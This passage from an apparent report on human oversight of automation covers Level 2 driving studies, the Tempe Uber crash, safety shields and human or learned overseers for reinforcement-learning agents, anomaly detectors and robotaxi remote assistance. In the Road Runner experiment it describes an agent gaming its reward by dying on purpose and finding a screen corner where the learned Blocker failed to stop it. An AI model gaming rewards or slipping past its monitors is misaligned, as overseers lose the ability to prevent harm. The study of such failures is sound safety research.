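The same experiment also provides some of the better evidence that people notice hazards the automation misses. After half an hour of faultless automation, roughly seven in ten drivers avoided an obstacle that the car ignored, with about three seconds to act and no alarm. But they were on a test track, had recently received instructions and were receiving reminders, advantages that a commuter who has owned such a car for more than two years does not have.

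### Seeing the hazard in time but acting late

In a recent simulator study, drivers were still slow even when they had no reason to expect the car to act. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) compared manual driving with hands-off Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The researchers told all 48 participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard on the road. Each participant drove both manually and with automation, in daylight and after dark, and met six hazards or potential hazards per drive.

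Drivers first looked at the real hazards about equally early with and without automation, but they braked or steered later with automation. The table gives the average time of the first reaction, measured from when each potential hazard became real.

| Hazard | Time to collision at that point | First reaction in manual driving | First reaction with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | 2 s | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after |
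| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 4 s | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning across the lane | 2.5 s | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

For the pedestrian from the left, the delay is almost one of the two seconds available. At the simulator's speed of 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 13 metres during the delay. When the automation was on, drivers were also much less likely to react at all to pedestrians who walked up to the road and then stopped. People driving manually often slowed or steered before it was clear what the pedestrian would do.

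The rules of the experiment may explain part of the gap. Participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking switched it off, so they couldn't brake as a small precaution, as they could in manual driving, without interrupting the automated drive. People who supervise real automation face a similar constraint. A worker who stops a robot because a shelf looks slightly odd has to justify the interruption, while a worker carrying the pallet by hand can put it somewhere else.

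Boredom can't explain the delay, since each drive lasted about nine minutes and something happened nearly every minute. Longer drives probably make hazard detection worse. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers pressed a button when they detected a hazard. Over 40 minutes, performance did not differ overall between manual and automated driving, but it deteriorated more with automation, and drivers increasingly raised false alarms and confused harmless events with dangerous ones.

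Lee and colleagues also cite a recent study by Hussain and colleagues, in which drivers responded faster to silent failures of the automation with their hands on the wheel than with their hands off. The Swedish track experiments found no such benefit. One possible reason is that drivers holding the wheel can feel the steering go wrong, but not a bag lying in the road.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was sitting in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the operator. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

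| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer round an unknown object partly in its lane | Still looking down |
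| 1.2 | Judges a collision imminent and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator has taken over | Begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The pedestrian was an out-of-model hazard because the software had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. The car had no formal safety shield, but a shield that relied on the same predictions would not have stopped it either.

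The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would likely have been able to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car was coming out of a bend when the radar first detected her, and drivers in a bend don't usually scan the area where she was. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 243 feet away. The car would have needed 2.1 seconds to stop if it braked as hard as the road allowed.

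An attentive person could have detected the pedestrian in Tempe, and likely would have, but the evidence doesn't show that one always would. Investigators found that the street lighting was good enough, and a police officer spotted a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet. But the officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and presumably knew what to look for. On the Swedish track, more than a quarter of the drivers failed even though they had about three seconds and were looking at the obstacle.

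This lapse also differed from the kind that Mackworth studied. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber, which filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also cut the crew of each car from two to one, leaving the remaining operator to watch the road and log events on a tablet. By the time of the crash, this operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

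Before the Tempe crash, Uber had also restricted the car's emergency braking in the belief that the operator would be watching. When the system detected an emergency, it waited a second before braking, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system did not alert the operator when this second began. The car then braked if it could still prevent the collision within the system's braking limits, but it would not brake hard merely to make an unavoidable impact less severe. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the operator as the main countermeasure in such situations. So when it was only possible to limit the damage, the design relied on a person who had either already reacted or wasn't going to react in time.

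Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. An impact at 10 miles an hour carries under 7 per cent of the energy of one at 39. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the exact results deserve some scepticism. However, an independent British organisation, Thatcham Research, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model of car either avoided it or slowed down a great deal.

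Uber had designed its car as if the operator's detection rate, $d$, were close to one, so it accepted a very low $q$ for damage limitation. After the crash it changed both by putting a second person back in each car, installing cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds, leaving Volvo's braking system on, and allowing its own system to brake hard even when it could only soften a collision.

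### Counting accidents that did not happen

A hazard that somebody notices in time leaves no wreck to investigate, so accident reports say very little about how often people succeed. If $P$ is the number of harms that people prevented, and $M$ is the number of harms that happened because the automation missed a hazard and nobody stopped it, then

$$d = \frac{P}{P+M}.$$

Counting $M$ is fairly easy, but $P$ depends on what would have happened if the human had not intervened. Suppose that safety drivers take over 100 times in a year and that 5 collisions happen anyway. If every takeover prevented a collision, $d$ is about 95 per cent. If only 20 did, it is 80 per cent, and if only 5 did, it is 50 per cent. Nobody can tell these cases apart by counting takeovers, because once the driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done. It might have braked by itself half a second later.

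Experiments avoid the problem by planting the hazard. On the Swedish track, 76 drivers met an obstacle that the car would not avoid, so the researchers knew exactly how many chances there had been. The drawback is that the drive is artificial, with a hazard after 30 minutes rather than 30 months.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, made up of experts from the US government and the aviation industry, used records from observers who sit in the cockpit on normal flights for its report *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013). Pilots had to manage an aircraft malfunction on about a fifth of those flights. Nearly all flights with such malfunctions end safely and never appear in an accident report. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook and colleagues at NASA use this figure to argue that the industry studies its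 rare failures closely and largely ignores what crews do well. They also interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers about anticipating and adapting to trouble on ordinary days.

They have a point about the imbalance, but the figure of 200,000 managed malfunctions overstates how many accidents crews prevented, because many malfunctions are minor and for many others the aircraft has a backup. Crews also learn of a good number of them from a warning light, so the figure is evidence that crews respond well to problems they know about, but only weak evidence that they notice problems without a warning. Cockpits also differ from cars and warehouses in having two trained people who check each other's work.

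Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has estimated what would have happened if its human drivers had not taken over from the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained driver at the wheel. Whenever the driver had taken over, the researchers could rerun the scene in a simulator with the software still in control and with models of how other road users would have behaved. The simulated car touched another road user or an object in 29 cases. Another 18 contacts happened on the road.

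The study shows that safety drivers sometimes stepped in when, as far as anyone can calculate, a collision would otherwise have followed, which a bare count of takeovers can't show. But the ratio $29/47$ doesn't mean that they catch 62 per cent of hazards. Some of the real contacts, such as another driver running into the back of the Waymo car, weren't hazards that the software had missed in any useful sense, and the safety driver could hardly have prevented them. Nearly all of the events, real and simulated, involved someone else making an error or breaking a traffic rule, so a simulated collision doesn't prove that the software had overlooked anything. The method also overcounts rescues if the simulated road users never jump out of the way, and undercounts them if they always do.

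Even a successful intervention can be hard to classify. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents with the automation on. In one, according to the NTSB, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. The operator may have prevented a head-on collision, but the records list the event as a crash.

### When people do notice

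People notice more when they are involved in the task that can go wrong. In the Leeds simulator, the same 48 drivers acted earlier when they were driving themselves. But giving a supervisor other work doesn't involve them in that task, and it can distract them from it. The joystick and fuel tasks drew the attention of Parasuraman's participants away from the gauges, and Uber's tablet gave its lone operator a legitimate reason to look away from the road.

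Whether people notice a hazard also depends on the cues they get, some of which are misleading. In the Leeds experiment, drivers took 1.5 seconds in daylight and 2.2 seconds after dark to first look at a pedestrian who approached from the left and then stopped. In the gauge experiments, the light marked "OK" stayed green while the software was failing, so participants had to rely on the pointer instead. A sagging shelf is a clear enough cue, but only for someone in that aisle who knows what it means.

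How much time people need to catch a hazard depends on how they are watching. If they have only two or three seconds, they must already be looking and ready to act, and a one-second delay caused by automation may decide the outcome. If they have eleven minutes, as with the bent rack, nobody has to watch continuously. A worker who walks past every ten minutes is certain to pass while the shelf is sagging. If the rounds are hourly and timed independently of the sagging, the chance is 11 in 60, or about 18 per cent. The worker may still fail to recognise the danger, but short, regular inspections don't require hours of unbroken attention, which people find hard to sustain.

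The person also needs information that doesn't come from the part of the system that has failed. If the operator in Tempe had looked through the windscreen, she could have seen a woman with a bicycle, however the software had classified her. A supervisor in a distant control room who saw only the software's labels, without the video that remote assistants usually receive, would have read "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" and had little reason to worry. Knight's staff, with their inadequate monitoring tool, were in a similar position.

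Finally, people need the authority to act and need to know that nobody else will. Uber's operator and the drivers on the Swedish track could take control at any moment by steering or braking, but this didn't help those who believed that the car was about to brake. In a warehouse, a packer might see the shelf sag but lack the authority to stop the robots, while the only person who has it, the shift manager, is at lunch.

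None of these people was supervising a shielded agent, whose failures may well be harder to detect. A good shield prevents the ordinary mistakes that would remind a supervisor that the agent can fail. The remaining failures are rarer, and the shield does not flag them. The supervisor is then in a similar position to the participants with constant software, except that the next failure may be a year away instead of five minutes.

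## What have experiments with people overseeing reinforcement-learning agents shown?

Much of the work on guarding a reinforcement-learning agent from outside builds on two papers from the summer of 2017. One relied only on a formal model to decide which actions were safe, and the other relied only on a person. Researchers have since developed the two approaches largely separately. Experiments that have a person back up a working formal shield, to see what happens when the shield misses something, are hard to find.

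### A shield in the learning loop

Before training starts, Alshiekh and colleagues build the game behind their shield from two automata, simple machines that follow a run step by step. One enters an error state when the run breaks the safety rule, the other when the environment does something that the model excludes. Each pairing of a state from one automaton with a state from the other becomes a position in the game. The hot-water tank has 602 positions. The algorithm strikes out the positions that break the rule, then those from which the environment can force play into a struck-out position, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining positions form the winning region $W$, so in position $g$, after observation $l$, the permitted actions are

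$$\{a : \delta(g,l,a)\in W\},$$

where $\delta$ gives the next position. The paper proves that this blocks no more than necessary. For every blocked action there is some environment, consistent with the model and with all the observations so far, in which the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

When a shield sits after the agent and replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, the designer can either penalise the agent for the dangerous action or give it the reward that the safe action earned. If the agent gets the safe action's reward, it may come to prefer dangerous actions, since they always turn out well. Penalties don't guarantee a safe final policy either, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. This matters for a human fallback because an agent trained behind a shield may have learned little about danger, and then it provides no second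 line of defence when the shield's model is wrong.

The experiments covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall. One grid also had bombs, which the robot could not stay on for more than two steps, and the other had a moving opponent. Only agents without a shield ended up with negative rewards. The car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation and did not affect how well the agent played. Shielded agents often learned faster too. In the grid worlds this was partly because an agent could submit a ranked list of actions and learn from each one that the shield rejected.

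These results about prevention are clear, but the models already included the hazards. The grid-world models were exact. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield got depth and oxygen readings directly from the simulator and so couldn't misread them.

### A person in the shield's place

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used a person in place of the shield. At each step of an Atari game, the overseer saw the screen and the agent's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. The game ran slowly enough for a person to check every frame. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions about what to block. The Blocker then guarded the agent alone for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.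 The researchers set its threshold low, accepting needless blocks to avoid missing catastrophic actions.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the overseer, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | One death per 10,000 frames, against one per 200 without oversight |

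Agents without any oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The researchers also trained agents using only penalties, with nobody blocking their actions. In principle, these agents could have learned to stop after a few catastrophes, but they never stopped completely. In Pong, they forgot what they had learned, because an agent that avoids the forbidden zone no longer receives the penalty and further training gradually overwrites the lesson. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A guard that blocks such actions therefore has to stay in place permanently, as in the shielding paper.

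The Blocker for Pong also worked on several agents that it hadn't been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The results were worse in Road Runner, a game in which a bird flees from a coyote. An agent can score more there by dying at the right moment, because the death lets it replay part of the easy first level. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an unguarded agent. The Blocker presumably failed because that corner looks unlike the rest of the screen.

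The researchers watched the videos, found the trick, went back through the 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This was post-incident diagnosis, and a twentyfold reduction is a lot for so little work. (The study doesn't separate the effect of the better labels from that of simply training the classifier again, and the agent went on dying at the lower rate.)

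### Did the overseers notice anything unforeseen?

The overseers did not have to detect unforeseen hazards. An Atari agent's deaths do no real harm, so the researchers chose which events would count as catastrophes, and two of them did the overseeing. When the paddle neared the bottom of the screen, they already knew that a catastrophe was close. To detect an unforeseen hazard, they would have had to notice something nobody had listed and work out that it was dangerous, as a warehouse worker must with a sagging shelf.

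They also had enough time. In Pong, which the researchers had slowed down for them, they took 0.8 seconds on average per observation. The team had also picked only catastrophes that it calls "locally avoidable", meaning that a change of course at the last moment can prevent them. Losing a point in Pong often isn't locally avoidable, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier. The robot at the bent rack is in a locally avoidable situation because it can keep hold of the pallet, but the robot sliding across a waxed floor is not.

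In Road Runner, a new route to a catastrophe that the team had already defined appeared only after the person had left. An overseer still at the screen would probably have blocked it, since the Coyote was plainly closing in, but the experiment didn't test this. It tested whether a classifier that imitates a person's decisions also copes with new situations as a person might, and this one didn't.

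In effect, the overseers specified a safety rule by giving examples. This was hardly necessary for Pong, because a shield could enforce a forbidden zone with a one-line rule. The method is more useful where people recognise the danger but can't easily write it down, and Saunders and colleagues argue that hand-coded checks don't scale to domains where accidents are diverse. The clean record in two games is therefore closer to a ceiling on the detection rate $d$ than to an estimate of it. It shows what attentive people can do for a few hours when they know the hazard and can slow the game down. It is consistent with the much lower rates in the driving and gauge-monitoring experiments.

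### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time for one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours.

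The overseer needed little time only because the agent had not yet learned to avoid the forbidden zone. Once it had, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. With an agent that careful from the start, the overseer would have had to watch for 110 days without a break to collect the same 120 examples. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms. The researchers estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all those rooms, and that overseeing it would take a person at least a year. In a shorter version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues call constant oversight "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms".

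Algorithms have changed since then, but agents that learn from less data don't necessarily solve the problem. According to the original paper, such agents may require more human time, because they learn to avoid catastrophes sooner and so produce fewer examples of them. A good shield would have the same effect. One proposed remedy is to let the person rest while the agent is in familiar situations, provided the algorithm that calls the person back "must have no false negatives".

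### Agents that decide when to ask

In robot learning, people often intervene to make training work at all. *UniIntervene++* (2026) compares several methods. In HG-DAgger the supervisor decides when to take over, while in ThriftyDAgger software decides. RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the person's correction need not be especially good. HIL-SERL stores corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. According to *UniIntervene++*, the operator generally still has to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. In its own system, a second learning agent decides when to intervene and supplies the correction. Human takeover remains as an "external safety backstop", so the person handles only the cases that the second agent also misses.

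Software needs some measurable sign that it should ask. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the entropy of the policy, which in bits is

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log_2 \pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$. An agent that is equally likely to pick any of four actions has an entropy of 2 bits. If it gives one action 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The agent asks an expert where entropy is high, within a fixed budget of advice, and the aim is to learn from less experience. A warehouse robot that has set thousands of pallets on sound racks would have the same low entropy at the bent one, so it wouldn't ask.

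*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) deals more directly with harm. It drops the assumption, made in nearly all learning theory, that an agent can recover from any error. Its agent asks a mentor for help when the current state is far from everything it has experienced, by some measure of distance between states. Under standard assumptions, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help. This result is theoretical and assumes an ideal mentor who gives good guidance when asked.

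The usefulness of the distance depends on what it measures. If the robot's state consists only of its position, speed and load, the distance between today's state, with the rack bent, and yesterday's, with the rack sound, is zero. Adding a camera image to the state makes the distance positive, but a harmless change, such as a new poster on the wall, would then make it positive too.

The agent is supposed to call a person for hazards that its model leaves out, but the monitor that triggers the call also relies on a model, and a hazard missing from both triggers no call. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) slightly reduces this problem. It contrasts its own notion of novelty with methods that learn when to defer by comparing how often the machine and the human expert succeed. Novelty covers conditions for which the agent has no learned model at all, so it is the better trigger for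 an unforeseen hazard, which has no success rate yet. But the novelty still has to show up in what the agent observes. The condition of no false negatives also can't be verified for unforeseen hazards, because that would require a list of them.

### Out-of-distribution detectors

This circularity is weaker if the monitor uses different information from the shield, or looks for anything unusual instead of particular dangers. An out-of-distribution detector, for example, flags inputs that differ from the system's training data. In their review, Hodge and colleagues describe some detectors that are built into the model they monitor and others that run separately. An alert from either kind can call an operator or start an automatic fallback.

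For reinforcement learning, they distinguish a change in what the agent observes, such as nightfall, from a change in how the world behaves, such as less grip under the tyres. Some detectors look for the second kind by learning how the environment normally responds to an action and comparing that with what happens next. Such a detector could help on the waxed floor. The mismatch gives a warning before anyone is in danger if the robot first brakes gently in an empty aisle, but only during the skid if it first brakes because someone has stepped out.

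Detectors have most trouble with unfamiliar things that look familiar. For example, a colleague crouching in a silver jacket may have the same shape and texture as a wrapped pallet. The review describes a detector by Fort and colleagues that recognised unfamiliar images of this difficult kind with over 90 per cent accuracy when given only the names of the unfamiliar classes. This method requires someone to think of those classes in advance.

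Detectors also react to differences that don't matter. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a ground robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, whose software may become highly uncertain under a black one. If the detector alerts a person in such cases, it adds to the false alarms that lead operators to distrust the system. An unusual input isn't necessarily unsafe, and the review criticises researchers who equate the two.

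A detector can still help with safety assurance. Before deployment, it can expose gaps in the training data, and engineers can set it a numerical target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. In operation, it can provide evidence that the conditions assumed in the safety case still hold. But according to the review, a system that performs correctly 99 per cent of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1 per cent. The review also notes that neural networks usually lack theoretical guarantees and that very few papers report how long their detectors take to run. These findings can support a claim that a monitor catches specified departures at a measured rate, but not that it will alert a person to every unforeseen hazard.

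Even a correct alert has to make sense to the person who receives it. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) analyse a hypothetical air-traffic-control assistant whose advice takes too long to understand. After this happens a few times, the controller may ignore the advice or follow it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when the system nears the limits of the conditions it was designed for, but add that these limits may be hard to detect. The paper presents a method of analysis and does not report an experiment.

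### Shields that learn their own model

Recent work on shields relies less on people and more on data. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the shield while the agent is learning. Suppose the data put an action's chance of leading to an unsafe state between 10 and 30 per cent, and the application allows up to 20. A cautious shield uses the 30 per cent estimate and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10 per cent estimate and allows it. Too much caution can stop the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less strict, but optimism allows more risk during training.

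One of their estimators also shows where an out-of-model hazard escapes. The designers list the possible outcomes of each action, and the software learns only the probabilities. If $D(s')$ is the number of times that outcome $s'$ has occurred, $k$ is the number of outcomes on the list and $w$ is a constant that smooths the estimate, then

$$\hat{T}(s') = \frac{w + D(s') - 1}{\sum_{t}\left(w + D(t)\right) - k}.$$

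Suppose that the list of outcomes for setting down a pallet contains "stays put" and "slips", that all 98 pallets so far have stayed put, and that $w$ is 2. The estimated probabilities are then 99 per cent for staying put and 1 per cent for slipping, although no pallet has slipped. The collapse of the rack isn't on the list, so its estimated probability is zero, and further safe deliveries won't change that. Brorholt and colleagues state that they assume an unchanging environment whose states and possible transitions are known.

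Other shields make different assumptions. The shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues guards against the worst of a set of plausible probabilities and keeps a running budget of how much risk the agent may still take. It permits every policy that is safe under that worst case, so it is no more cautious than necessary given its data. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned component called the backup critic. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield that simulates what follows from each safe action to choose a good one. In the paper's grid worlds, the method coped with differences between the simulation and the environment without further training.

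### What the studies measured

| Study | The person's part | What the study measured or set out to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | None | Prevention of rule violations; speed of learning |
| Saunders and colleagues | Blocked known catastrophes, later corrected the Blocker's training data | Prevention; death rate before and after the correction |
| *UniIntervene++* | Takes over as a last resort | More efficient training |
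| *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* | Gives advice on request | Better training from less experience |
| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* | Idealised mentor | Theory: performance close to the mentor's, even when errors are irreparable |
| *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* | Idealised mentors | Theory: performance relative to the mentors, who intervene ever more rarely |
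| Brorholt and colleagues; Hamel-De le Court and colleagues; *ProSh*; Jin and colleagues | None | Prevention of rule violations; reward |

None of these studies measured how much a person reduced the damage once harm had begun, and none compared that role with detecting hazards before harm. The Atari experiments could hardly have done so, because a catastrophe there is complete as soon as it happens and the game then carries on or restarts, leaving nothing to contain or repair. A fair comparison would need a task in which harm grows over time and a hazard that is new to both the software and the participants. Some participants could block actions in advance, while others could intervene only afterwards.

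## Does it help if the machine stops and asks a person?

Driverless taxis have taken the agent that asks for help out of the laboratory. When the software in one of these cars can't make sense of a scene, the car can slow down or stop, send pictures to a person in an office and wait for a reply. Stopping can stretch the time budget from seconds to minutes, because the car is no longer getting any closer to the hazard. (It may also be standing somewhere dangerous, which is a separate problem.)

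In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while its software keeps driving. In *remote driving*, the person steers, accelerates and brakes. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant's usual tasks as identifying an unknown object, approving a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, or suggesting a different one. A separate fleet manager watches the whole fleet. Earlier researchers had argued that nobody can form a detailed picture of one vehicle's surroundings while overseeing all the others.

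### Five steps to an answer

In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), Philip Koopman lists five steps that have to work. Koopman is a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has studied self-driving car safety for more than 25 years.

1. The software recognises an unusual case and reduces the risk, for example by stopping.
2. It calls for help over a reliable connection.
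3. A skilled assistant is available, with some system for deciding whose call comes first.
4. The assistant comes to understand the scene.
5. The assistant has the authority to act, or can pass the case to someone who has.

If each step worked 95 per cent of the time once the steps before it had worked, the whole chain would work 77 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented, as are all others in this section that have no source.)

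The machine makes the first detection, and the person only classifies what the machine has already picked out. For hazards outside the system's model, the detection rate is therefore

$$d = a\,c,$$

where $a$ is the share of those hazards for which the car stops and asks in time, and $c$ is the share of those requests that end safely. If $a$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.95, $d$ is 0.285. Perfect assistants would raise it only to 0.3, while a car that asked about twice as many of the hazards would double it.

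Recognising an unusual case is difficult because, as Koopman defines it, it is anything the training did not cover well enough, even if it looks ordinary to people. His examples include people dressed in yellow and a pedestrian who is standing still but moving at 20 miles an hour, such as someone on an electric scooter. Koopman writes in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that many robotaxi incidents happened because the car did not detect that it needed to ask for help. For instance, cars from two companies have driven into freshly poured concrete.

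The assistants don't make up for this, because they aren't watching the cars. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about remote assistance. The published replies include *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a maker of driverless trucks, and a letter from Waymo. Waymo wrote that its assistants wait in a pool until a car sends a request, deal with it, usually in seconds, and return to the pool. They therefore aren't alerted when a car fails without sending a request.

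### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. No barrier separated the two directions of traffic, so Texas law required oncoming drivers to stop as well.

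An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past in the lane to the taxi's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the taxi did the same, and there was no crash.

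These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB has since added a similar incident on 25 March to its investigation. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that US regulators also began examining on 9 November whether a December 2025 software recall had fixed the problem.

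Judged by Koopman's steps, the process began well. The taxi stopped when the drivers around it did not, its call went through, and someone answered. But that person misjudged the scene. The NTSB's account doesn't cover what the taxi would have done without an answer. If it would have waited until the stop arms folded away, then the human fallback turned a safe stop into a hazard. An assessment that looked only for hazards people had caught would miss one that a person created.

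Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning, so the human drivers at the scene showed no better judgement. Unlike the automated vehicle, though, they had not first stopped and asked for a second opinion.

### What a one-word answer leaves out

The taxi asked in a single question whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was another kind of bus, that the lights were off, or that the assistant couldn't see them. The question also gave the assistant no way to report that children were getting on, which a bystander would have mentioned first. Koopman stresses the importance of context. Drivers stop at a stop sign on a post and then go, but they must stay stopped for one on the side of a school bus.

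Asking the assistant an open question, such as what the car should do next, would have made them look at the whole scene. It would also have taken longer, and Waymo measures its assistants on speed as well as accuracy. The NTSB has not reported what the assistant saw or how long they looked, so nobody outside the investigation can yet tell whether the question's wording, the pictures or momentary carelessness caused the mistake.

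Koopman notes that remote operators lack directional sound, cannot feel bumps, and have poor video at night. On East Oltorf Street, however, it was daylight and the weather was clear. He also estimates that someone called into a chaotic scene may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* raises another possibility, that a slow connection gave the assistant an out-of-date picture. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because Waymo puts the median one-way delay to its American centres at about 150 milliseconds, the taxi was stationary, and the stop arms were still out when it drove off.

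Even a very good assistant may not settle the matter with one word. Suppose that the software had put the chance of active signals at 90 per cent, and that assistants get this question wrong once in 50 times. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.02}{0.9\times 0.02+0.1\times 0.98}\approx 0.16,$$

or about one in six. A car that treated the answer as final would set off. A car that combined the answer with its own estimate would wait, or ask someone else. If a second assistant independently said "No", the chance would fall to 0.4 per cent, although two people looking at the same poor picture are hardly independent. The two possible mistakes also have very different costs: a wrong "Yes" delays an empty taxi briefly, while a wrong "No" may kill a child.

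Waymo says that its software can reject bad advice, and gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. In that case the car's own sensors contradicted the suggestion, but in Austin the assistant supplied the fact that the software was unsure of, so the software had much less to check the answer against. The same weakness had appeared two years earlier, in January 2024, when a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in San Francisco that it could go while the traffic light was red, according to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. The car entered the junction, and a moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably while trying to avoid it. No injuries were reported.

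### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm this. According to Waymo's explanation, reported by the Cyprus Mail, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose in "a concentrated spike", replies came late, and the delays added to the congestion. Videos showed cars stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. Hundreds stalled and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Waymo halted the service and resumed it a day later.

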